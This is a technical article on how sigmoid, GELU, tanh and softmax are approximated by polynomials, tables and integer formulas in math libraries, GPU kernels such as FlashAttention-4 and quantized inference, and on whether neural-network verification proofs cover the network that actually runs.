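# Approximate activation functions in deployed neural networks and what a verification proof covers

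## The smooth network, its surrogate and the network that runs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, usually produced by automatic tools, to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody tested. Such a proof is about a mathematical function, but phones, cars and data centres run programs. One place where the program differs from the function is the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. Several common ones, including sigmoid, GELU and softmax, contain exponentials or similar functions whose values a computer can almost never store exactly, so software and chips approximate them with a short polynomial, a stored table or an integer formula.

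### The activation functions

Each neuron in a layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The number that enters the activation function is the pre-activation, written $z$ below. The simplest activation in wide use is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Two older ones are smooth curves:

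$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \tanh(z)=\frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps every number into the interval from 0 to 1, and tanh maps every number into the interval from −1 to 1. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since $\tanh(z)=2\sigma(2z)-1$.

Softmax acts on a whole vector and turns it into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

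Implementations usually subtract the largest input from all the inputs first so that the exponential cannot overflow, as Price, Vellaisamy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mugi*, a chip design for language models. The subtraction does not change the result in exact arithmetic, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, but in finite arithmetic it changes the intermediate values and therefore the rounding.

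GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)=\frac{z}{2}\left[1+\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

The error function erf is an integral with no elementary closed form, and the same paper offers two cheaper formulas, $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$ and

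$$\mathrm{GELU}_{\tanh}(z)=\frac{z}{2}\left[1+\tanh\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\bigl(z+0.044715\,z^{3}\bigr)\right)\right].$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the tanh formula in every experiment, so the measurements that introduced GELU are measurements of its approximation.

ONNX, an open file format for trained networks, uses one operator name, *Gelu*, for two different functions, the erf form and the tanh form, and selects between them with an attribute. Its expected outputs at $z=1$ are 0.84134474 for the erf form and 0.841192 for the tanh form, a gap of about 0.00015. The constants are also worth checking, because Price and colleagues print the tanh formula correctly once but then give a rearranged version with 0.004715 in place of 0.044715. Using the misprinted constant would give about 0.8325 at $z=1$, an error nearly sixty times the gap between the two legitimate forms.

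### Verification claims

A safety claim about a network has the form "for every input in a region, the output lies in a safe set". Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as

$$x\in D_{\mathrm{in}}\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\in D_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The standard example is robustness. For a photograph $c$ that an image classifier labels correctly, the region contains every image that differs from $c$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. The claim is that the classifier gives all of these images the same label as $c$. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reduces this claim to an inequality by adding a final layer that subtracts each class's score from the score of $c$'s class. The task is then to prove that none of the differences is negative anywhere in the region. The margin is how far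 the differences for the other classes stay above zero, and it determines how much numerical error there can be without changing the label.

A verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues call it sound if every claim it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true claim true. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would therefore be sound but useless. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) instead calls an algorithm sound if it never wrongly answers "true" or "false", and complete if it always terminates. The text below uses the definitions of Szász and colleagues. Under either set of definitions, "true" means true of the function that the verifier takes as its model of the network.

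### Why verifiers use piecewise-linear functions

ReLU has two phases and is linear in each. Once a verifier has fixed the phase of every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and a solver for linear inequalities can decide that case. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ cases, so checking them all takes finite time. The problem is NP-complete, and all known exact methods can take exponentially long on the worst instances, but good solvers skip most of the cases. One common method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which records each ReLU's phase in a variable restricted to 0 or 1.

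A sigmoid has no phases to enumerate. Isac and colleagues proved that exactly deciding claims about networks that may contain ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked whether an algorithm exists that decides every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie gave the only known positive answer, which assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recovers their result from an explicit list of axioms, also assuming the conjecture.

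Allowing a tolerance removes the obstacle. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a version of the problem in which the verifier need only distinguish cases where some input brings the output within a distance $\delta$ of the forbidden region from cases where every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. For networks six neurons wide with sigmoid, tanh or GELU, this version is NP-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as exact ReLU verification.

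Practical tools obtain their slack by replacing the activation curve with line segments. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) find the interval that the pre-activation of each activation $\psi$ can reach, choose breakpoints in it and join them with line segments to get $\hat\psi$. They bound the largest gap $e=\max_z|\psi(z)-\hat\psi(z)|$, and the MILP model allows the neuron to output anything within $e$ of $\hat\psi(z)$. More segments shrink $e$ but enlarge the MILP, so an optimiser distributes a fixed number of segments over the neurons. Any such $\hat\psi$ is also a weighted combination of ReLUs, so existing ReLU verifiers can take it as input.

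The idea goes back to Pulina and Tacchella, who divided the domain of sigmoid or tanh into equal intervals, bounded the function on each, and used smaller intervals when a proof failed. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses steps instead of sloping segments, with one staircase below the curve and one above it.

With the error term $e$, the model includes every output that the smooth network can produce, so a claim that holds for the model also holds for the smooth network. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a counterexample found in the model may be spurious, meaning that the original network never produces it. If the engineer leaves out the error term, the proof covers only the line segments.

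### Three functions and two kinds of error

The smooth network $f$ is the function on real numbers with exact sigmoid, GELU or softmax. Its surrogate $s$ is the piecewise-linear replacement that a verifier can analyse exactly. The executed network $g$ is the function that the deployed software and hardware compute, including every approximation and rounding. On some machines, $g$ gives different outputs for the same input on different runs. Szász and colleagues treat its value at an input as the set of all outputs that can occur, so a claim about $g$ must hold for every output in that set.

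Most deployed networks compute in floating point, which represents a number as a significand times a power of 2. Single precision, the usual default in machine learning, stores 23 bits of significand and 8 of exponent, and double precision stores 52 and 11. Some accelerators use shorter formats such as the 16-bit bfloat16 and 8-bit FP8. The spacing between neighbouring numbers, called a unit in the last place (ulp), grows with their size. In single precision it is about 0.00000012 just above 1, and it is 2 just above $2^{24}$. The exact result of an operation usually falls between two representable numbers, so the hardware rounds it to one of them, with an error of at most half an ulp when rounding to the nearest.

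Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, as in an example Szász and colleagues use to illustrate precision. In single precision, $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ gives 1. A pre-activation can be a sum of thousands of products, so two machines that add them in different orders can feed different numbers into the same sigmoid.

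Many small or integer-only chips use fixed point instead. The chip stores each number as an integer to be multiplied by a scale fixed in advance. With a scale of 1/256, for example, the integer 384 represents 1.5. The representable numbers are evenly spaced. Addition is exact in any order as long as the sums fit into the available bits, but a product has more fractional digits than the format can hold, so the chip must discard some.

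Two separate errors lie between an activation in $f$ and its counterpart in $g$. Suppose that a chip uses a polynomial $p$ in place of $\sigma$, and that $\tilde p(z)$ is the number it returns after rounding at every step. Then

$$|\sigma(z)-\tilde p(z)|\;\le\;|\sigma(z)-p(z)|\;+\;|p(z)-\tilde p(z)|.$$

The first term on the right is the approximation error, which is the same on every machine because it is the difference between two formulas evaluated in exact arithmetic. The second is the rounding error, which depends on the number format and the order of operations.

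Approximation error and rounding error can each occur without the other. SoftSign, $z/(|z|+1)$, is a substitute for sigmoid that needs only an absolute value, an addition and a division, so code can follow its formula with no approximation error. In exact arithmetic it never decreases. Manino and colleagues show that rounding alone breaks this property in single precision, where SoftSign returns 0.9375 at 15 and a value one ulp lower at an input slightly above 15.

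Whether the choice of GELU form or rounding causes the larger error depends on the number format. At $z=1$, the two GELU forms differ by 0.00015, about 2,500 times the single-precision spacing there, so using the wrong form in a proof would introduce a far larger error than the final rounding. In bfloat16, the spacing there is about 0.004, and both values round to the same number.

### One sigmoid on its way to a chip

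When an engineer trains, exports and deploys a classifier that contains a sigmoid, a different piece of software can change the sigmoid at each stage.

1. In the training framework, the sigmoid is already a floating-point computation. Debian's copy of *Numerical accuracy*, a note from the documentation of the framework PyTorch, puts single precision at about seven decimal digits.

2. The export step writes the network to a file. ONNX's *Sigmoid* defines the operator by the formula $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and a list of four permitted floating-point types. The method for computing the exponential is left open, and Manino and colleagues observe that formats of this kind lack the detail that verification of an implementation needs. Arm's *TOSA Specification* (2023), a rival operator standard, does aim at defined accuracy constraints across different processors.

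3. The runtime that loads the file rewrites the network for speed. ONNX Runtime applies almost all of its rewrites by default. Some merge a normalisation step into the preceding layer's weights, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can shift the rounded pre-activation. A rewrite that swaps in approximate GELU on graphics processors is off unless the user enables it. The documentation reports a negligible effect on accuracy, with a score of 87.05 against 87.03 on a question-answering test. That is an average over test questions, whereas a verification claim concerns the worst input in a region.

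4. The compiler can replace the function itself. Apache TVM has a pass, FastMath, that converts expensive nonlinear functions to "their fast but approximate counterparts". Compilers also choose the order of additions: OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification*, which defines operations for machine learning compilers, leaves the order of a summation to the implementation.

5. The mathematical library supplies the exponential, typically through a polynomial on a short interval. A compiler flag can select which routine runs. In LLVM's *support fastMath and other non-supported mathOp*, a change to a widely used compiler project, one such flag redirects the exponential on NVIDIA chips from the ordinary library routine to an approximate one.

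6. The chip determines the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Stability*, a chapter on the company's Tile IR compiler format, promises deterministic execution only for a fixed toolchain, configuration and hardware target, and allows 32-bit instructions to emulate 16-bit ones that a chip lacks. On an integer accelerator, a table of stored values may replace the whole formula.

All three networks can have the same weights and the same "Sigmoid" label in the exported file. A robustness certificate for this classifier may have come from a solver that modelled the curve as line segments, or from an analysis that enclosed the exact curve. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness for the exact curve does not guarantee soundness for the deployed computation, and researchers have built networks whose certificates fail when the network runs. Anyone who relies on such a certificate therefore needs to know whether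 it is a proof about $s$, $f$ or $g$.

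## Exponentials and activations in math libraries and GPU kernels

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax all contain an exponential, and much of the gap between $f$ and $g$ therefore depends on how software computes $e^x$. CPUs generally have no instruction for it, so math libraries compute it with additions, multiplications and direct changes to the bits of a floating-point number. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) do have an exponential instruction, but it has become a bottleneck on recent chips, so the fastest code now uses a polynomial for part of the computation.

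### Range reduction and the polynomial

No short polynomial can follow $e^x$ from about −87 to 88, the range that single precision can comfortably hold, but a polynomial of degree 3 to 6 can follow it closely over a short interval. Range reduction rewrites the input so that the polynomial need only cover such an interval. Floating-point numbers already store a power of 2, so the reduction works in base 2. With $y=x\log_2 e$, we have $e^x=2^y$ and

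$$2^{y}=2^{n}\cdot 2^{r},\qquad n=\lfloor y\rfloor,\qquad r=y-n\in[0,1).$$

For $y=-3.4$, rounding down gives $n=-4$ and leaves $r=0.6$. Then $2^{-3.4}=2^{-4}\times 2^{0.6}\approx 0.0625\times 1.5157\approx 0.0947$.

The polynomial's job is to approximate $2^r$. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, a program for running language models on NVIDIA GPUs, use a cubic, whose coefficients appear in full in Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*. Rounded to eight decimals and written in Horner form, which needs only one multiplication and one addition per degree, it is

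$$p(r)=\bigl((0.07711909\,r+0.22756439)\,r+0.69514614\bigr)\,r+1.$$

At $r=0.6$ the three steps give 0.27384, 0.85945 and 1.51567, against an exact value of 1.51572.

The last step restores the power of 2. Single precision stores the exponent with 127 added, so any number from 1 up to 2 has 127 in its exponent field. Adding $n=-4$ changes the field to 123, which divides the number by exactly 16. The result is 0.094729, and the exact answer is 0.094732, a relative error of about 0.003%.

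The cubic above is a minimax fit with its constant term held at 1. A minimax polynomial is the one of a given degree with the smallest worst-case error on the interval, and programs such as Sollya search for it. The cubic's relative error ranges from about −0.009% to +0.009% across the interval. A Taylor cubic takes the same number of operations and is exact at $r=0$, but its error grows to 0.56% at $r=1$, about sixty times the minimax fit's worst case.

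Many libraries round $y$ to the nearest integer instead of rounding down, which centres the interval on zero. For −3.4 that gives $2^{-3}\times 2^{-0.4}$, with the same product. Irabor and Casas (2026), in *Reorienting the Vector Axis*, write out a routine of this kind in a port of PyTorch's CPU attention code to a RISC-V processor:

1. Replace any $x$ below −87 with −87, so that the power of 2 stays in range.
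2. Let $k$ be the integer nearest to $x\log_2 e$.
3. Compute $r=x-k\ln 2$, which lies within about 0.35 of zero.
4. Evaluate a degree-6 polynomial for $e^r$ in Horner form.
5. Shift $k+127$ into the exponent field of an empty number to make $2^k$, and multiply.

Step 3 subtracts two nearly equal numbers. At $x=50$, $k$ is 72 and $72\ln 2$ is about 49.9066, so $r$ is about 0.0934. Single-precision numbers near 50 are 0.0000038 apart, so rounding the product before the subtraction can shift $r$ by 0.0000019, enough to put the final exponential off by 16 ulps or more. The standard remedy, Cody–Waite reduction, splits $\ln 2$ into a large part, with few enough significant bits that its product with $k$ is exact, and a small correction. Juffa's *A more accurate, performance-competitive implementation of expf()* uses 0.693145752 and 0.00000142860677. Many processors also offer a fused multiply-add,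 which rounds only once, after the addition. This removes most of the loss even without a careful split.

### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax from one exponential

Software can calculate $\sigma(z)$ by computing $E=e^{-z}$, adding 1 and taking the reciprocal. With $E=0.0947$, the value from the example above, $\sigma(z)=1/1.0947\approx 0.9135$. A small relative error $\delta$ in $E$ changes the sigmoid by about $\sigma(1-\sigma)\delta$, which is at most $\delta/4$.

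Tanh is less convenient because its exponential formula, $\tanh z=(1-E)/(1+E)$ with $E=e^{-2z}$, works well for large $z$ but badly near zero. At $z=0.0001$, $E$ is about 0.9998, and rounding it can introduce an error of 0.00000003. The numerator is only 0.0002, so the result can be wrong by about 2,000 ulps. A library that keeps tanh accurate to a few ulps needs a different formula for small inputs, such as one that uses a dedicated routine for $e^x-1$.

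Softmax divides each exponential in a row by the row's sum, so an error that multiplies every exponential by the same factor cancels out. Errors that differ between elements do not cancel, which matters when one row mixes two ways of computing the exponential.

### How accurate library functions are

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires correct rounding for the square root: the result must be the representable number nearest to the exact one. For functions such as the exponential it only recommends this, so libraries differ. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compared thirteen libraries. A single-precision function of one variable has about 4.28 billion finite inputs, and they tried all of them. Their maxima are therefore true upper bounds for the versions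 and machines they tested, with rounding to nearest. A selection, in ulps:

| Library | exp | exp2 | tanh | erf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GNU 2.42 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Intel 2025.2.1 | 0.506 | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.780 |
| Musl 1.2.5 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.968 |
| Microsoft 2022 | 0.501 | 2.14 | 1.27 | 3.99 |
| Arm Performance Libraries 25.07 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 2.59 | 1.93 |
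| CUDA 12.8 (NVIDIA GPUs) | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.82 | 1.04 |
| ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD GPUs) | 1.00 | 0.871 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

These errors are small in absolute terms. The worst entry, Microsoft's erf, is off by at most 0.00000024, hundreds of times less than the 0.00015 difference between the two forms of GELU at $z=1$. But a library with an accurate exponential may compute other functions less accurately. Microsoft's exponential is within 0.501 ulp, while its erf, which exact GELU needs, is off by up to 4 ulp.

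A library's name and version do not always determine the result. Gladman and colleagues point out that the GNU and Intel libraries select code at run time based on the processor. With an older GNU version, the exponential of 32.56463242 differed by one ulp between two Intel machines, apparently because only one of them used fused multiply-add.

Correct rounding would remove this variation, because each input would have only one permissible output for a given rounding mode. It is difficult because the exact value can lie very close to the midpoint between two representable numbers, and the routine must carry enough extra precision to determine which side it is on. In single precision, this takes little extra computation. Nagy (2022), in *integration of CORE-MATH routines into Musl?*, reported that the exponential needs a polynomial of order 5 instead of 3.

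CORE-MATH is an open-source collection of correctly rounded functions designed to be included in existing libraries. It covers nearly all the single- and double-precision functions in the current C standard, according to *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*. The GNU C library uses CORE-MATH code for its thirty correctly rounded single-precision functions, and AMD uses it for tanh on CPUs.

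RLIBM, a project of Rutgers University's Architecture and Programming Languages Lab, gets correctly rounded results by requiring only that the polynomial's value round to the right number. In bfloat16 the number nearest to $2^{0.6}$ is 1.515625, and every real number between 1.51172 and 1.51953 rounds to it, so a polynomial that lands anywhere in that interval gives the correct result. For a fixed input, the value of a polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so each input contributes two linear inequalities. RLIBM finds the coefficients by linear programming over all inputs, and has produced functions for bfloat16, 32-bit floating point and several other formats. FlashAttention-4's cubic gives 1.51567 for $2^{0.6}$, which is well inside the interval, although it is about 400 ulps off in single precision.

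Correctly rounded functions are becoming easier to get. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, Zimmermann (2026) reported in February that at least one library had a correctly rounded double-precision version of every one-variable function in the 1999 C standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. By August, Zimmermann had added that Intel's library offers some functions in both a default version and a correctly rounded version with the prefix "cr_". An engineer who wants a reproducible sigmoid can therefore specify the exponential exactly. The sigmoid will still include rounding from the addition and division, and its input will still depend on the order in which a long sum is added.

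GPUs have weaker guarantees. NVIDIA's special-function unit (also called the multi-function unit) approximates $2^x$ in one instruction. Juffa, who once maintained the CUDA math library, explains that the library's ordinary single-precision exponential uses this instruction for speed and, at the time of writing, had a maximum error of 2.319 ulps. Juffa's replacement uses only ordinary arithmetic, stays below 0.866 ulp and ran slightly faster than the built-in function on one older card. A fast-math compiler flag substitutes `__expf`, which Juffa describes as several times faster and much less accurate. NVIDIA's *Single Precision Intrinsics* lists similar approximations for other functions, including tanh. The built-in PyTorch sigmoid and tanh that Hu timed on NVIDIA's GB200 also use the special-function unit.

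Vendors publish error tables for these functions, but they measure error in different ways. NVIDIA counts ulps from the correctly rounded result, whereas Gladman and colleagues count from the exact value, so an error of 2 in NVIDIA's table can be up to 2.5 by their count. AMD's *HIP math API* gives the ulp difference at the input with the largest absolute error in a test range, which may not be the largest ulp difference. LLVM's *Add GPU math conformance test results to support page* gives the largest distance observed from a correctly rounded result computed on a CPU. According to NVIDIA's guide, as quoted in Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision*, its figures come from "extensive but not exhaustive tests" and are not guaranteed bounds. A proof that assumes one of these figures is only as reliable as the tests behind that figure, unless someone repeats the exhaustive search for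 the version in use.

### FlashAttention-4

Most language models use attention layers, which compare each token of text with the others. The layer multiplies query vectors by key vectors to get a matrix of scores, applies softmax to each row, and uses the resulting weights to average value vectors. Softmax needs one exponential per score, and the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention programs split the matrix into tiles so that it never has to be stored whole in slow memory.

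NVIDIA's Blackwell generation multiplies matrices faster than the previous generation, Hopper, but computes exponentials at the same rate. According to Zadouri and colleagues, each processor core of a B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. A tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with vectors of length 128, needs $4\times128^3/8192=1024$ cycles for its two matrix products and $128^2/16=1024$ cycles for its exponentials. On Hopper, the matrix rate was half as high, so the products took twice as long as the exponentials.

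FlashAttention-4 moves some of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary multiply-add units, which would otherwise be partly idle, and evaluates the cubic there. To find the integer part it adds $2^{23}+2^{22}$ to the exponent, rounding down, and subtracts it again. Single-precision numbers of that size are exactly 1 apart, so the addition drops the fraction. Zadouri and colleagues compared polynomials of different degrees with the hardware instruction on four million random inputs between 0 and 1. The largest relative errors were:

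| Method | In single precision | After rounding to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware instruction | 0.000000141 | 0.00389 |
| Degree 3 | 0.0000877 | 0.00390 |
| Degree 4 | 0.00000305 | 0.00389 |
| Degree 5 | 0.000000144 | 0.00389 |

The cubic's error of 0.0000877 is about 600 times the hardware's. The program then rounds the result to bfloat16, which alone introduces an error more than forty times larger than the cubic's. Zadouri and colleagues conclude that degree 3 is enough for attention, and report that it matches the hardware to within one bfloat16 ulp on 99% of inputs. The error bound implies that this match holds on every input, because two numbers that agree to within 0.009% can only round to the same bfloat16 number or to neighbouring ones. Based on the cubic's average error, they should round to different numbers about 1% of the time.

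Four million samples are a small part of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so the table is not a proof. This hardly matters for the cubic, because its approximation error is a smooth function of one variable and is easy to bound. Hu's check on a dense grid of inputs gives an error of 0.0000876. The hardware instruction's error is harder to bound because its internal formula is not in the program.

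Using the polynomial everywhere would take too many registers, the small, fast stores that hold intermediate values. FlashAttention-4 therefore applies it to 10–25% of the entries in each softmax row and uses the hardware exponential for the rest. A blog post also titled *FlashAttention-4* describes this share as a tunable parameter that divides each stretch of 128 scores between the two methods. The smooth softmax gives equal scores equal weights regardless of their position in the row, but in FlashAttention-4 their exponentials can differ by almost 0.009% before rounding if one comes from the polynomial and the other from the hardware. Two nearly equal scores can even come out in the wrong order.

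FlashAttention-4 also rescales less often. It reads a row of scores tile by tile and subtracts the largest score so far, so a new maximum would normally require it to multiply the accumulated results by a correction factor. It skips this step unless the maximum has risen enough that the correction would be by a factor of 256 or more. The final division would cancel the difference in exact arithmetic, but in finite arithmetic skipping corrections changes the rounding. A row's rounding can also depend on other rows, because the chip processes rows in groups of 32 and rescales the whole group if any row needs it.

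These choices can change. Zadouri and colleagues tune the polynomial's share to the balance between matrix and exponential speed, and the later B300 chip doubles the exponential rate. In one of Hu's tests, computing a third of the eligible exponentials with the cubic made the forward attention computation only 1.2% faster than using the hardware alone. The largest relative difference across the test's outputs and gradients, measured over whole arrays, was 0.00086. Developers may therefore have reason to change the mixture for a gain of a percent or two, and a proof about one setting would not automatically cover the next. Newer versions of NVIDIA's cuDNN library have also adopted many of FlashAttention-4's optimisations, according to the FlashAttention-4 post.

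### Polynomials for sigmoid, tanh and SiLU

Hu tried to speed up other activations in the same way, using polynomials of degree 3 and 4 computed entirely in bfloat16. This is more demanding than FlashAttention-4's approach, which computes the polynomial in single precision and converts only the result to bfloat16. The experiments include sigmoid, tanh and SiLU ($z\,\sigma(z)$), which many language models use where older ones used GELU.

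The method begins with symmetry. Since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, the function $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12$ only changes sign when $z$ does. A polynomial $p$ fitted for positive inputs therefore serves for negative ones too:

$$\tilde\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\mathrm{sign}(z)\,p(|z|),\qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{SiLU}}(z)=\tfrac z2+|z|\,q(|z|).$$

Here $q$ is a separate fit for SiLU, and exact GELU splits in the same way. A polynomial grows without bound as its input grows, so the program clamps large inputs first. One degree-4 sigmoid approximation uses a polynomial fitted for inputs up to 5 and clamps inputs at 5.28125, so its output is constant beyond that point.

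Hu then searches over degrees, fitting intervals and clamps. For each candidate, the search solves for the coefficients in double precision, rounds them to bfloat16, and replays the Horner steps, rounding after every multiplication and every addition. The GPU's fused instruction does both operations with a single rounding, so the final selection repeats the test on the chip, with operations in the same order as in the deployed code. The search is worthwhile because a higher degree reduces the approximation error but adds rounding steps, and in bfloat16 the added rounding error can exceed that reduction. In each of six sweeps over degrees 3 to 6, at least one polynomial had a larger maximum error than one of lower degree.

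With rounded coefficients but otherwise exact arithmetic, the degree-3 sigmoid is off by at most 0.00544 and the degree-4 tanh by at most 0.00961. Both maximum errors are larger than the 0.0039 spacing between bfloat16 numbers just below 1, so rounding to bfloat16 does not hide the approximation error as it does in FlashAttention-4.

Run on their own in a different 16-bit format, the polynomial programs, including separate ones for derivatives, were 1.19 to 2.19 times as fast as PyTorch's built-in versions when the data fitted in the chip's cache, and 1.00 to 1.70 times as fast when it did not. Inside a model the gains shrink, because the activation is a small part of the work. Hu also trained four pairs of models, one with the built-in function and one with the polynomial, to about 100 billion tokens each:

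| Function replaced | Speed-up of a full training step | Change in training loss |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU in ordinary layers | 2.7% | +0.0786 |
| Tanh that limits attention scores | 2.9% | +0.0025 |
| Sigmoid used instead of softmax in attention | 0.3% | −0.1073 |
| SiLU in expert layers, of which each token uses a few | 8.0% | +0.0028 |

Each row has only one pair of losses, which is too few to separate the effect of the polynomial from ordinary variation between training runs. The large improvement in the third row is a reason for caution and does not show that a cruder sigmoid is better.

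Putting a polynomial into an already trained model is riskier. Hu substituted degree-4 versions into five published models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next word (lower is better). In Qwen3 30B, perplexity rose from 7.648 to 7.655 with Hu's coefficients and to 7.651 with coefficients from Sollya. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 8.734 to 198 with Hu's coefficients and to almost 299,000 with Sollya's. That model's average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests fell by 0.51 percentage points with Hu's coefficients and by 39.8 with Sollya's. The two polynomials had the same degree and algebraic form, and ran at nearly the same speed. Neither a speed test nor a few accuracy benchmarks would have reliably exposed the problem.

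### How much softmax error trained models tolerate

*Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) tests softmax approximations in ten language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and alters only the step that turns attention scores into attention weights. Its main measure is perplexity on about 199,000 next-token predictions from Wikipedia text.

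A model can lose many of its softmax weights with little effect on perplexity. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping only the largest half of the weights in each row raised perplexity by 0.131%, and keeping a quarter raised it by 0.828%, although keeping about 1% raised it by 90%. The relative sizes of the remaining weights matter more. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the above-average scores in one layer and weighted them equally, the loss was higher than with softmax weights on the same positions, whichever of the model's 28 layers they changed.

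They also rounded scores to a grid of 32 intervals per row, four times finer near the row's largest score than at the bottom. Perplexity rose by between 0.052% and 0.822% across the ten models. The placement of the intervals mattered as much as their number, and a placement with a larger numerical error could do less harm to the model. With 21 intervals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving resolution towards the largest scores raised the average error in the logarithms of the weights by 27.9% but reduced the increase in the model's loss by 71.7%.

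No single measure of distortion reliably predicted the harm to a model either. Zhu and colleagues flattened and sharpened the attention weights by equal amounts, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. Flattening did more harm than sharpening in seven models and less in two, and the remaining model showed no clear difference.

They then built a much cruder exponential, Rowmax-H15, into FlashAttention-4. It rounds the exponent to the nearest half and returns $2^k$ for a whole number $k$ and $1.5\times2^k$ for $k+\tfrac12$. For example, it rounds −3.4 to −3.5 and returns $1.5\times2^{-4}=0.09375$, which is about 1% too small. The error is largest for inputs just above a quarter, where the function returns 1.5 instead of about 1.19. This is an error of 26%, roughly 3,000 times the cubic's maximum.

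Even so, perplexity rose by only 0.091% to 0.492% in the five models tested. The attention computation ran 12.4% faster on texts of 8,192 tokens when each token could attend only to itself and earlier ones, and 25.8% faster without that restriction. Those speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, but the perplexity figures come from the bfloat16 version on texts of 2,048 tokens, so the loss of accuracy may be different in the setting where speed was measured. For the 8-bit version, Zhu and colleagues could only simulate the effect on one model. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so it can rise only slightly even if there is a large change on particular inputs, which a robustness proof also has to cover.

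## Activation tables and integer polynomials in quantized inference

Phones, microcontrollers and many accelerators run networks in integer arithmetic, mostly on 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so software can compute the sigmoid of each one in advance and store the results in a table. Other schemes keep the values in wider integers and evaluate a short polynomial. The errors are much larger than in a floating-point library. Just rounding an output to 8 bits adds an error of up to 0.002, more than 30,000 times the rounding error of a good single-precision sigmoid.

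### Scales, zero points and rescaling

Affine quantization represents a real number $r$ by an integer $q$ through

$$r=S\,(q-Z).$$

The scale $S$ is a positive real number, and the zero point $Z$ is the integer that represents 0. TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for mobile devices, uses the scheme from *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017). The scheme requires 0 to have an exact code because many layers pad the borders of an image with zeros.

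Suppose a layer's weights have scale $S_1$ and zero point $Z_1$, its inputs have $S_2$ and $Z_2$, and its outputs have $S_3$ and $Z_3$. Substituting the formula into a weighted sum and solving for the output code gives

$$q_3=Z_3+M\sum_j (q_{1,j}-Z_1)(q_{2,j}-Z_2),\qquad M=\frac{S_1S_2}{S_3}.$$

Everything inside the sum is an integer. The processor adds the products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit accumulator, where the order of addition does not affect the result unless the sum overflows. The bias is a 32-bit integer with scale $S_1S_2$ and zero point 0, so the processor can add it directly to the sum.

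The multiplier $M$ is the only non-integer in the formula. Jacob and colleagues found that it always lay between 0 and 1, so their converter writes it in advance as $M=2^{-n}M_0$, with $M_0$ between ½ and 1, and stores the 32-bit integer nearest to $2^{31}M_0$. At run time the processor multiplies the sum by $M_0$, shifts the result right by $n$ bits with rounding, adds $Z_3$ and clamps the result to the 8-bit range.

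For example, if weights have scale 1/128, inputs have scale 0.02, pre-activations have scale 1/16, and all three zero points are 0, then $M=0.0025=2^{-8}\times0.64$. An accumulator value of 6,500 represents $6500\times0.02/128=1.015625$. Multiplying 6,500 by 0.64 gives 4,160, and dividing by 256 gives 16.25, which rounds to 16. The activation function therefore receives code 16, which represents exactly 1.

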